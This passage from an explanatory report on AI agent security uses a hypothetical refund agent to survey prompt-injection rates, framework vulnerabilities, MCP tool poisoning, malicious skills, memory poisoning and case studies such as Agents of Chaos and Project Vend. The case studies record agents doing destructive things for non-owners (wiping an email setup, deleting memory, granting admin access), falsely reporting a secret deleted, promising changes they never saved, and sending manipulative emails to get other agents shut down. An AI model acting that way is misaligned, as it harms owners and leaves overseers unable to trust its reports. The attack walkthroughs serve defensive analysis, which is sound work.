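(The measured 63% matches the figure in the previous example only by coincidence.) The gap arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, just as Agent B always failed on the same kind of email while Agent A's failures were spread evenly. Claude Opus 5's computer-use result is an extreme case. About 15 of Shade's 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Around 7.5% of attempts in that scenario succeeded, which gives an attacker an even chance of at least one success after about nine tries. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

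For the company with the mailbox, the average matters less than whether its agent resembles the one scenario or the 13. The company can't learn this from a published system card, because the answer depends on its tools, instructions and data.

Frequent attacks put a company at risk even if no single attacker is persistent. If ten hostile emails arrive each day and 0.2% of them work, the company can expect one success about every 50 days. Most fraudsters probably write worse attacks than the ones Gray Swan selected, so the real success rate could be much lower. But Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout their competition, even for the strongest models, with no sign that attackers were running out of effective attacks.

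### Can training solve the problem?

The argument for training models to resist these attacks is that success rates have fallen quickly. On Anthropic's coding test, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against its successor, Opus 5. OpenAI's internally measured success rate for indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published when Opus 4.5 was new, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" but said the company was working towards agents that could do valuable tasks without significant risk from it. After the results for Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that Anthropic might have reached that goal for web browsing, since no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

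Anthropic obtained that zero with auto mode switched on, which adds checks on the text coming into the model and the actions going out. Without these safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, so training alone did not produce the result. By a standard statistical rule, zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios.

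The gains from training are uneven. Claude Mythos 5 resisted attacks about as well as Opus 5 in the coding test, where 0.45% of attacks on it succeeded. In the browsing test without safeguards, 29.7% succeeded, compared with 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. A deployer can't assume that a model that resists injections in one kind of work will resist them in another. Anthropic had kept the browsing scenarios out of training, so the large improvement from Opus 4.8 (31.5%) to Opus 5 can't come from memorising them.

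David C doubts that training can ever fully prevent prompt injection, because he thinks it imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, which has invested heavily in such training, conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues also want protection outside the model, because the same attack templates worked on models from several developers. They note that defences that had blocked every known attack later failed when people adapted their attacks to them.

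Falling attack rates are compatible with David C's claim that no amount of training gives a guarantee, and nothing in the system cards contradicts him. A parameterised query stops SQL injection the same way every time, whereas a trained model might fail on any new wording. Training may well make the chance of failure small enough for an agent that can do little harm, but an agent that can do serious harm needs limits that hold even when an attack on the model succeeds.

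David C suggests judging the harm by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the refund agent as described so far, the attacker could read every customer's record, email those records to any address, and issue any number of refunds of up to $200 each.

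## What weaknesses come from frameworks, plug-ins, memory and credentials?

An attacker can sometimes reach the refund agent's tools even when the model does exactly what its instructions ask. The software that runs the agent may have a bug, a plug-in may be malicious, or a note the agent saved last week may be false. Any of these problems does more damage if the agent's credentials allow more than its task requires.

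### Flaws in framework code

Frameworks can have the same bugs as any other web software. Langflow is an open-source application for building agents by dragging components onto a screen and connecting them. Versions before 1.3.0 had a web address that ran code sent by anyone, without requiring a login (Help Net Security, *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)*, 2025).

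An attacker could run code on an exposed Langflow server with a single web request. Such code can often read the keys stored on the server, so a company that ran its refund agent there could have lost its payment key to someone who never wrote to the support mailbox. NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from 7 April 2025. Attackers did exploit the flaw, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May.

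LangChain, a widely used agent framework, can save its objects as text and rebuild them later. It marks these objects with the key "lc". According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664*, two functions failed to neutralise this key when it appeared in a user's data, so an attacker could submit data that LangChain later rebuilt as one of its own trusted objects. The main danger was theft of secrets such as passwords. The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. The fixed version no longer loads secrets from the server's environment by default, according to Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*.

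Developers could fix this completely with code that neutralises the key every time, as they can with SQL injection but not with prompt injection. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* classifies the flaw as unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding objects from untrusted data), which programmers studied long before language models existed.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps, has had many such flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories, each describing one flaw, from 31 January to 15 April 2026. About half concerned either the gateway, which connects OpenClaw's parts, or the code that receives messages from chat services.

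An OpenClaw user can list the people who may give the agent orders, but at least 13 advisories describe how, on several chat services, the software compared this list with names that senders can change. On Nextcloud Talk, an attacker could rename himself "alice" and give orders as Alice. The developers fixed this by checking only the permanent account number. For Telegram, the project's own tests had confirmed that matching by username worked, because the developers considered it a feature. A refund agent that recognised customers by the display name on an email would have the same flaw.

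OpenClaw drew unusual attention from security researchers, so its total may reflect their effort as much as its quality. Other agents have these problems too. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 44 flaws in five popular agent applications and confirmed each by triggering it.

A fix also protects only those who install it. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checked 63,243 LLM services on the public internet and found that 45.6% had at least one publicly known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. This figure is a poor estimate for agent frameworks today because three products (Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify) account for over 90% of the vulnerable services, and the flaws date from 2023 and 2024.

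### What the Model Context Protocol checks

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a company connect its agent to tools that other people wrote and run. An MCP server sends the agent's framework a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input format. The framework puts the descriptions into the prompt and forwards the model's calls to the server.

Software can check that a call has the right format, and a server that follows the protocol's authorisation rules can reject an access token meant for a different server. Neither check shows whether the tool does what its description claims. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, add that public registries, where people find servers, do little to vet a server or confirm who owns it. Once a server is connected, the agent's software carries out the model's calls without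 checking them independently.

A model relies on tool descriptions to learn how to use its tools, so an attacker can put an instruction in a description. Researchers call this tool poisoning. Suppose a company connects a parcel-tracking tool whose description says to include the customer's full record with every query. The model may send the record, and no check fails because the request has the right format and a valid token.

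A tool can also change after the company has approved it. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently. Another 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same registry identity, a change the protocol never reports to people who have already installed the server. Most of these changes are probably innocent, but a malicious one would look the same to the deployer.

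Estimates of how many servers are unsafe vary widely:

- Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and estimates that about 7.6% have a high-severity flaw. The scanner's raw figure was 11.14%, which Kraishan reduced after checking 414 findings by hand.
- Li and Gao analysed 67,057 servers in six registries and identified 833 vulnerable ones, as well as 18 with suspicious descriptions.
- An earlier study of 1,899 servers found ordinary flaws in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026).
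- Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 running servers on the public internet and found 68 flaws serious enough to report.

Estimates for ordinary flaws are within a factor of about six of each other. There is no settled figure for tool poisoning, as estimates for hostile or misleading tool descriptions range from 0.03% to 5.5%, a difference of about two hundredfold. Researchers can recognise a missing login in code fairly easily, but they have to judge whether a sentence in a description is an attack or just clumsy documentation.

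Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access. These servers weren't all necessarily open to attack, since a server can use another kind of login or offer only public data.

### Malicious skills

A skill is a folder with written instructions and sometimes scripts, which a user installs to teach an agent a new job. The framework loads the instructions into the prompt. OpenClaw users share skills through a registry called ClawHub, where one user published a skill named "yahoofinance". Suwansathit and colleagues describe the attack:

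1. A user installs the skill to look up share prices. OpenClaw doesn't check a signature or otherwise confirm where the files came from.
2. OpenClaw puts the skill's instructions into the prompt, with the same standing as instructions from the user who runs the agent.
3. The instructions claim that the skill needs an extra program and give a link to it.
4. The agent passes this on to the user, who trusts the agent and runs the program.
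5. The program gives the attacker control of the computer. The skill never looks up a share price.

Many legitimate tools need an extra program, so the agent handled this skill as it should handle an honest one. OpenClaw's limits on which commands the agent may run didn't help, because the user ran the command. A signature would have shown only that the files hadn't changed since the publisher signed them, and the publisher was the attacker. Scanners had little to find because the harmful code was on other websites.

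*MalSkillBench* (2026) describes another skill, "project-init", that makes the agent download and run the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never opens the skill again.

The most alarming count comes from Cisco, which sells security products. As *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports, Cisco put the number of malicious skills planted in ClawHub at over 800, or roughly 20% of the registry. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026), two academic scans of much larger collections, confirmed far lower shares:

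| Count | Skills covered | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco (vendor) | ClawHub | over 800 (about 20%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000, from seven registries | 400 (0.27%) |

Cisco's count and the academic ones could both be right. If 800 skills made up 20% of ClawHub, the registry held only about 4,000 at the time, and one group uploading in bulk could easily have produced a high share. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the malicious activity it found to a single actor. *MalSkillBench* traces most of the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub to a few large campaigns.

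The academic shares are minimums because they include only confirmed cases. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and found 82 with a concealed attack, but it reviewed only a sample of the skills it flagged, so dividing 82 by 134,934 would understate the rate. None of these counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

Registries remove malicious skills when someone reports them. All 157 malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* disappeared after disclosure. The registries' own scans are less dependable. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that claim to have security checks.

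### False memories

An agent that saves notes between sessions can carry an attack forward. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of such attacks, assumes an attacker who can alter something the agent reads in one session but can't touch its instructions, its memory software or anything it reads later. That is enough, as an invented case at the support mailbox shows:

1. On Monday, a fraudster asks about a delivery and mentions that the finance team has exempted him from the 30-day limit.
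2. The agent answers the question and saves the exemption as a fact about this customer.
3. On Thursday, he asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived 45 days ago. The framework loads the saved note, which now looks like the company's own information.
4. The agent issues the refund.

*PerMIT* (2026) argues that defences which check one turn at a time are not enough, because each message can look harmless on its own. It cites the Trojan Hippo attack, in which one tool result plants an instruction that stays dormant until a later session.

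The best-documented case is a research demonstration, *Hidden in Memory* (2026), in which hostile content from outside sources made commercial models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about the user. The models could then use these false memories in another conversation, after the hostile content was gone. Warnings added to the prompt helped some models but not others, and attackers could adapt to them.

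*MemPoison* (2026) found that checking each note before the agent saves it is a much weaker defense against attacks that go beyond planting one corrupted entry. An attacker can spread false information across several entries that look harmless separately, or write a note that affects the agent only when a certain topic comes up.

*PerMIT* points out that memory shared between users can also spread errors without an attacker. If staff make an exception for one customer and the agent records it as a general rule, every later customer may get the same treatment.

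A deployer can partly protect an agent's memory with ordinary engineering, such as keeping each customer's notes separate, recording where every note came from and letting the agent save only a few fixed fields, such as a preferred language. But an agent that can save only those fields loses much of the benefit of memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that an agent that freely saves and retrieves notes performs better on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

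### Broad credentials and the confused deputy

David C compares a model that obeys injected text to a confused deputy, an idea much older than language models. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original example. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a runnable program, had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. A user who had no right to touch the billing file in that directory named it as the place to save debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

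The compiler used its own permission to carry out the user's request. This wasn't a bug in the usual sense, because the compiler was allowed to write to the directory and the user was allowed to choose a file name. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an agent does the same when an employee asks for everyone's salaries and it looks them up with its own access to the personnel database. The employee may be honest, but the agent should still have checked what the employee was allowed to see. A programmer can enforce this by running the search with the employee's permissions.

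The problem is harder when the request comes from a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The bank can confirm which program made the request but can't tell that the instruction came from a stranger's email.

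Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested whether common software would catch such a payment. The software tested was the frameworks LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a deployer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the particular values in a call are allowed. They confirm that the account number is text, but not that it belongs to the right person.

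In the demonstration, a script simulating a hijacked model sent a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. When Mellafe Zuvic added a check against a list of approved accounts, the same request failed. The shop was a mock-up and no money moved. Stripe's servers may also apply checks that aren't in the public code. Still, the result extends what Dantuluri and Sundi found for LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen to software that handles payments.

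An early version of the added check had an ordinary bug. It accepted "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number", as a payment amount, because testing whether NaN is greater than a limit always returns false.

Cheaper models may make these gaps more dangerous. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models with injected requests worded to look like part of the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the forbidden action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 100% for GPT-4o mini to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The difference matters because companies have good reason to choose a cheap model for a busy support mailbox. However, the figures come from one independent researcher and measure attempts in a sandbox.

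Stolen credentials are a problem even if the model never makes a bad request, because many services accept a token from whoever holds it. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) records a flaw in OpenClaw's control page. The page took a gateway's address from a web link, connected to it automatically and sent the user's token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that after one click on a hostile link, an attacker could use the token to connect to the victim's own gateway, loosen the sandbox and tool settings, and run commands on the computer. Limiting OpenClaw to local connections didn't help, because the victim's browser made the connection. The Hacker News (2026) puts the severity at 8.8 and dates the fix to 30 January.

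The bug leaked the token, and the token's broad permissions let whoever obtained it control the machine. The developers could fix the bug with an update. A token that could send messages but not change security settings would also limit the damage from any later leak.

### How many flaws depend on the model?

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 2,888 known flaws in open-source AI software and asked whether an attacker needs a language model to exploit each one. For 41 of them, the answer was yes. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, labelled the risks in 100 advisories from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Along with the OpenClaw advisories and the older study by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, they give a rough idea of the proportions:

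| Study | Sample | Flaws linked to what the model reads or writes |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 flaws in 230 components | 41 (1.4%) |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | 470 OpenClaw advisories | 11 (2.3%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 529 flaws in 77 projects | 24 (4.5%) |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 GitHub advisories | 18 (18%) |

The percentages differ largely because the studies use different samples and definitions. Most of the 2,888 flaws do not involve language models, and among the 116 that do, the share is 35%. Shifat and colleagues could give an advisory several labels, so an ordinary bug that hostile text can trigger counts towards their 18%. Wang and colleagues classify 18.5% of their flaws as specific to LLM systems, but most of these are problems such as loading a malicious model file, which causes harm before the model processes any text.

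All four studies nevertheless find that most recorded flaws are conventional. Shifat and colleagues looked for new kinds of coding error in a wider set of 295 advisories and found none. The most common errors included letting an outsider's input run as code.

But advisories are a biased record. They describe faults in particular software, usually ones a developer can patch. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in hostile text doesn't fit that format, so the counts understate it. The flaws that need a model also tend to be more severe. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of those they studied have the highest severity rating, a much larger share than among conventional flaws, though their paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the gap.

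Many model-dependent flaws also involve a weakness in conventional software. In 20 of the 41 cases, the model writes code or a formula and other software runs it. Langroid, another agent framework, had such a flaw. An attacker could get the agent to put a malicious expression into a data query, and could gain control of the server when the framework evaluated it. Developers can stop the framework from running such expressions unchecked, whatever the model writes.

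Security researchers have concentrated on attacks against the model more than on flaws in the software around it. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers published between 2023 and 2025. About 66% dealt with hostile inputs such as prompt injection, and only four papers (4.7%) dealt with tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. Hossain and colleagues think this balance doesn't match the real risks. Advisory counts can't prove them right, because they measure how many flaws people have found, not how much damage the flaws have caused. But attackers have exploited Langflow through the kind of flaw those four papers cover.

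## What goes wrong when agents deal with real people?

A stranger who wants another customer's records can ask the agent for them and, if it refuses, make up a story and ask again. He doesn't have to find a bug or hide instructions in a document. Benchmarks include few such attempts because their simulated customers follow a written brief. In two longer trials, one by academic researchers and one by Anthropic, real people dealt with agents for weeks and could say whatever they liked.

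### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents set up in February 2026. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave them ordinary tasks and also tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source agent software with the 470 security advisories. Four (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6.

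Each agent had an email account, memory files and its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and isolated from the researchers' own computers. It could run shell commands on that machine and rewrite its own instructions. People and agents talked to each other on Discord, a group chat service.

Every agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner. The agents' instructions made this distinction less clear. According to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*, the instructions were to help any researcher who asked for help with administrative tasks. The support agent is in a similar position, since its job is to help strangers, but only with their own orders.

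### Obeying strangers

One researcher, a non-owner, got Ash to hand over other people's emails in a few small steps:

1. He complained that Ash had lost his emails and then blamed him for it. Ash apologised.
2. He said he was running late because of the fault and asked to see his messages. Ash listed his own four emails.
3. He mentioned that his colleagues had written too, and asked for a table of every message since the day before. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them nothing to do with him.
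4. He said the subject lines didn't help and asked for the text. Ash sent him the contents of nine emails that weren't his.

Ash should have granted only the second request. Each later request went a little further than the last, and the researcher always gave a practical-sounding reason. A fraudster could do the same at the support mailbox by complaining about a lost order and then asking for "all recent orders" to help find it.

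Doug and Mira, the two agents on Claude, also listed directories, moved files and ran other commands for a non-owner without consulting their owner. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents carried out most requests that didn't look harmful, even when the requests had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. When a non-owner asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but it revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

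### Refusing the secret but sending the email

The researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner, Danny, and filled Danny's mailbox with messages. In one exchange, Danny asks for a refund on a pair of shoes and gives his bank account number and his Social Security number, which Americans use to prove their identity.

A man asked Jarvis, an agent he didn't own, for the Social Security number in the email, and Jarvis refused. When he asked for the full email instead, Jarvis sent it, including both numbers. He then asked Jarvis to check whether its list of recent emails was complete. The list grew from six to 18, including a letter to a friend about Danny's health and a relationship Danny hadn't told his parents about.

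A filter on outgoing messages could have caught the two numbers, because they have a recognisable format. It would have been less likely to catch the letter, which contains no account numbers and is private only because of whom Danny wrote it to. A rule that Jarvis may show Danny's emails only to Danny would have protected both, and software can enforce that rule if it can identify who is asking.

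### False identities

A non-owner tried to impersonate Ash's owner, Chris, by changing his own Discord display name. Ash had already refused him several times in that channel. It noticed that his permanent user ID hadn't changed, and refused again.

He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. In that channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it judged him by his name and tone. It followed his orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, take a new name and give him administrative access.

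OpenClaw's developers fixed a similar mistake by making their code always check the permanent account number. Ash checked the number in one channel, but nothing forced it to do so in the next. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's account number into the agent's instructions. They consider this only a partial solution because an agent may work on services that offer no such number.

After the two weeks, Shapira used the same trick to pose as Chris. She told Ash that a named person was trying to harm Chris, and asked it to tell others about the emergency. Ash emailed its whole contact list and more, and within minutes participants were asking her about the message. Ash also tried to post the story on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but failed because its account happened to be suspended.

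#### A rule book that a stranger could edit

Another non-owner, a researcher, gained influence over Ash without impersonating anyone. He proposed that they co-write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document.

He later added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways, including one on which it had to try to get other agents to shut down. When he reminded Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. He then reworded the instruction, sometimes using the refusal as a guide, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It sent manipulative emails to Flux, and it removed people from the server because a table in the document listed them as banned.

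This is a delayed indirect prompt injection. The document was harmless when Ash saved the link, so a check then would have found nothing. Ash also sent the link to Jarvis without being asked. Agents can pass on useful knowledge in the same way. Doug taught Mira to download research papers, and the two worked out together why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine.

### Disproportionate reactions

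Shapira told Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep it secret. Ash agreed, but then mentioned on a public channel that there was a secret, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm, and when she did, it wiped its email setup.

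Ash asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, but it asked the wrong person. The email setup belonged to its owner, Wendler, who didn't know about the plan and had to reinstall the setup by hand. A confirmation step protects an owner only if the agent asks the owner. A customer, for example, will say yes if the support agent asks whether he is sure he wants a refund.

In another case, Ash gave up more and more under pressure. It had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, with good reason, and Ash offered to remove his name. He dismissed every offer as too small:

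- Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files.
- It showed him the changes it had made to its memory.
- It offered to delete the whole memory file, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate.
- It agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other users.

Wendler ended the incident with a single message telling Ash that it owned the server and should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models helpful and responsive to distress also makes them easy to exploit in this way, but they didn't test this explanation. At a support desk, an agent that raises its offer each time a customer calls the offer inadequate would soon reach its $200 limit.

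### Tasks that never end

The researchers tried to trap Ash in a loop, with mixed results. When asked to watch its files until they stopped changing, Ash checked for about three minutes and finished. When asked to write a timestamp into a file and also monitor that file, it started two background programs that would run forever and declared the setup complete.

In the longest loop, a non-owner told two agents, Ash and Flux, to reply to each other's messages and add a question each time. They continued for about an hour at the owner's expense, designed a protocol for coordinating agents during that time, and then stopped on their own.

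People can also mistake a prompted conversation between agents for an endless loop. The idea for the test came from an incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop talking, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages.

The agents Doug and Mira each kept a growing file about their conversations with Shapira because she had asked them to remember everything. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB, and after the tenth the email server stopped working. The agents hadn't warned their owner about the growing load. Ten attachments totaled only about 100 MB, and each agent had 20 GB of storage, so a full disk is an unlikely cause. The emails probably hit some smaller limit, and the memory files may not have contributed to the failure.

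The loop most relevant to the support mailbox started when an owner, with no ill intent, told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. Nobody had told the agent when to stop, so it kept answering emails it had already answered. The team revised the instruction for several days and finally limited the agent to unread emails. If each answer had included a refund, some customers would have been refunded several times.

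### False reports

After Ash reset its email, it reported that the secret was gone. Wendler opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. Ash had wiped only the email program on its own machine. Northeastern University's article says Ash reset "the entire email server", which overstates the damage, since the emails survived.

Ash destroyed something its owner needed and didn't delete the one thing Shapira had asked it to delete. Agents also make such false reports in benchmarks, as the AppWorld results show, but there a program can compare the report with the final state, whereas Ash's false report was discovered because its owner looked.

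Some of the agents' other reports were partly true. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory files and told the man who had complained that the record was gone. But the names were still in the current conversation, and Ash soon mentioned him to somebody else. Ash correctly explained the difference between its memory files and the conversation, but the explanation sounded like an excuse.

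The agent Mira said it had learned a lesson and would refuse certain file requests in future. The researchers found no such rule in its memory files, so it may well have agreed to the same request the next week. When an agent promises to change, its owner should check that the change has been saved.

The agent Quinn had finished looking up the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai when its answer broke off with "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to Moonshot AI's service, which repeatedly cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects. Quinn's owner couldn't tell the cutoff from an ordinary technical fault.

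### Attacks that the agents resisted

Five of the 16 cases in *Agents of Chaos* describe attacks that failed. One agent, Ash, decoded a hidden message, recognised it as an attempt to steal data and refused to pass it on to other agents. It ignored commands written inside an image and rejected more than 14 versions of a trick using fake system tags. It also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when Shapira called this a harmless exercise.

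Some of the refusals are very close to requests that the same agent carried out:

| Agent | What it refused | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvis | Giving out a Social Security number | Sending the whole email containing the number |
| Jarvis | Changing a bank account number in a stored email | Showing stored emails to a non-owner |
| Ash | Obeying a false "Chris" in the same channel | Obeying a false "Chris" in a new channel |
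| Ash | Following commands hidden in code or an image | Following commands in a document that a non-owner could edit |

The refused requests looked like attacks, while the successful ones looked like office work. The refused requests involved an identity number, forged records or hidden code, and models have probably seen many examples of these in training. On the study's website, Shapira (2026) similarly concludes that agents can resist manipulation, at least when the threat is easy to recognise. A deployer who tests the support agent only with obvious attacks would therefore get too favourable a result.

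Two agents, Doug and Mira, correctly rejected a deceptive email, but for a poor reason. A researcher posing as their owner, Andy, had emailed them to warn that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents judged the email to be a trick and checked by asking Andy on Discord, where he confirmed his identity. An impostor with access to the account would have given the same answer, so the check could not show whether the warning was true. The agents then congratulated each other on spotting the trick, although both had relied on the same flawed check.

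Doug's warning to Mira was more impressive. Doug noticed that Shapira had asked both agents to reveal and move files after some friendly conversation about research, and, without being asked, it told Mira that this was a pattern.

### How much can the study show?

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, and they say they didn't estimate how often those failures occur. A single success is enough to prove that an attack is possible. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, but the team didn't record every failed attempt, so a reader can't tell how often such an attack works.

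The study can't rank the two models either. Ash, which ran on Kimi, appears in more than half of the cases, while the agents on Claude appear in five. The worst outcomes all happened to agents on Kimi, but those agents also faced more attacks.

A stronger objection is that the reported failures came from using OpenClaw against its own security guidance. The guidance describes a personal assistant for one user and advises against giving untrusted people direct access to the agent's chat channels. The researchers gave twenty people that access. They also gave the agents unrestricted shell access, which isn't the default, and placed no limits on their tools.

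Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and call their system "homebrewed", but reply that publicly deployed agents will inevitably meet people who impersonate owners, apply pressure and plant instructions. They want to show how quickly an agent with broad powers becomes exploitable once people can talk to it freely, not to criticise an unfinished product or claim that its failures can't be fixed.

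Some evidence suggests that careless setups are common. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites a second-hand figure, apparently from the news site Mashable, that 63% of internet-connected OpenClaw installations require no login. However, a missing login is a different mistake from inviting strangers into a chat. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) calls OpenClaw highly representative of current agents because companies often copy or adapt such open-source projects for their own products.

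The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Ash could wipe its email setup and its own instructions only because it had permission to change them. With narrower permissions, the same manipulation would have done less damage. But Ash and Jarvis disclosed private emails just by reading a mailbox and replying, which any email assistant must be able to do. And a company can't follow OpenClaw's advice to keep strangers away from an agent whose job is to answer them, so the advice in effect rules out using OpenClaw for the support mailbox.

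### Which failures can developers fix?

Shapira and colleagues distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering can probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. Scheduled tasks often failed to run until an OpenClaw update fixed them midway through the study. The lack of a tool for deleting emails was also contingent, and Ash might never have used the reset if it had had one.

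They trace the deeper failures to three things that the agents lacked:

- **A record of whom the agent serves.** The instructions named an owner, but the model had no dependable way to tell the owner from anyone else or to weigh their interests. It tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently.
- **A sense of its own limits.** The agents started endless programs and filled up storage without recognising a problem or handing it to a person.
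- **A private place to work things out.** The agents lost track of who could read which channel. Ash wrote on a public Discord channel that it would reply "silently via email only".

Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a job, while one at level 3 can also recognize when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. They place their own agents at level 2, although these could install software and rewrite their own instructions, actions suited to level 4. The support agent's tool for passing a case to staff has the same weakness if the agent alone decides when to use it, because the agent may not recognize when it needs help.

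Shapira and colleagues count both the false "Chris" and the constitution among the fundamental failures, because a model reads instructions and data as one stream of text. It is hard to see why the two belong together. Ordinary software can check an account number before it lets anyone delete files, whatever that person writes. This check would have stopped the false Chris on Discord. It would have done less about the constitution, because Ash had permission to read the document and act on the server, and the software couldn't detect that the rules came from a stranger.

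Better models may also help more with some cases than others. A more capable model might see that wiping an email account is a foolish way to delete one message. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the agents' common sense was especially bad when several users wanted different things. But even a model with good common sense can't verify a name if the software gives it nothing to check the name against.

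### A shop run by Claude

Most people who write to a support mailbox want a refund or a discount, not control of the company's server. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, comes closer to showing how an agent handles such requests. For about a month, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the fridge and played the wholesaler.

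Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it ran the shop poorly. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When employees started asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes at a loss.

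Customers also talked Claudius into discounts, and it gave some goods away. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. As with Mira's lesson about file requests, the agent's agreement didn't change what it did later.

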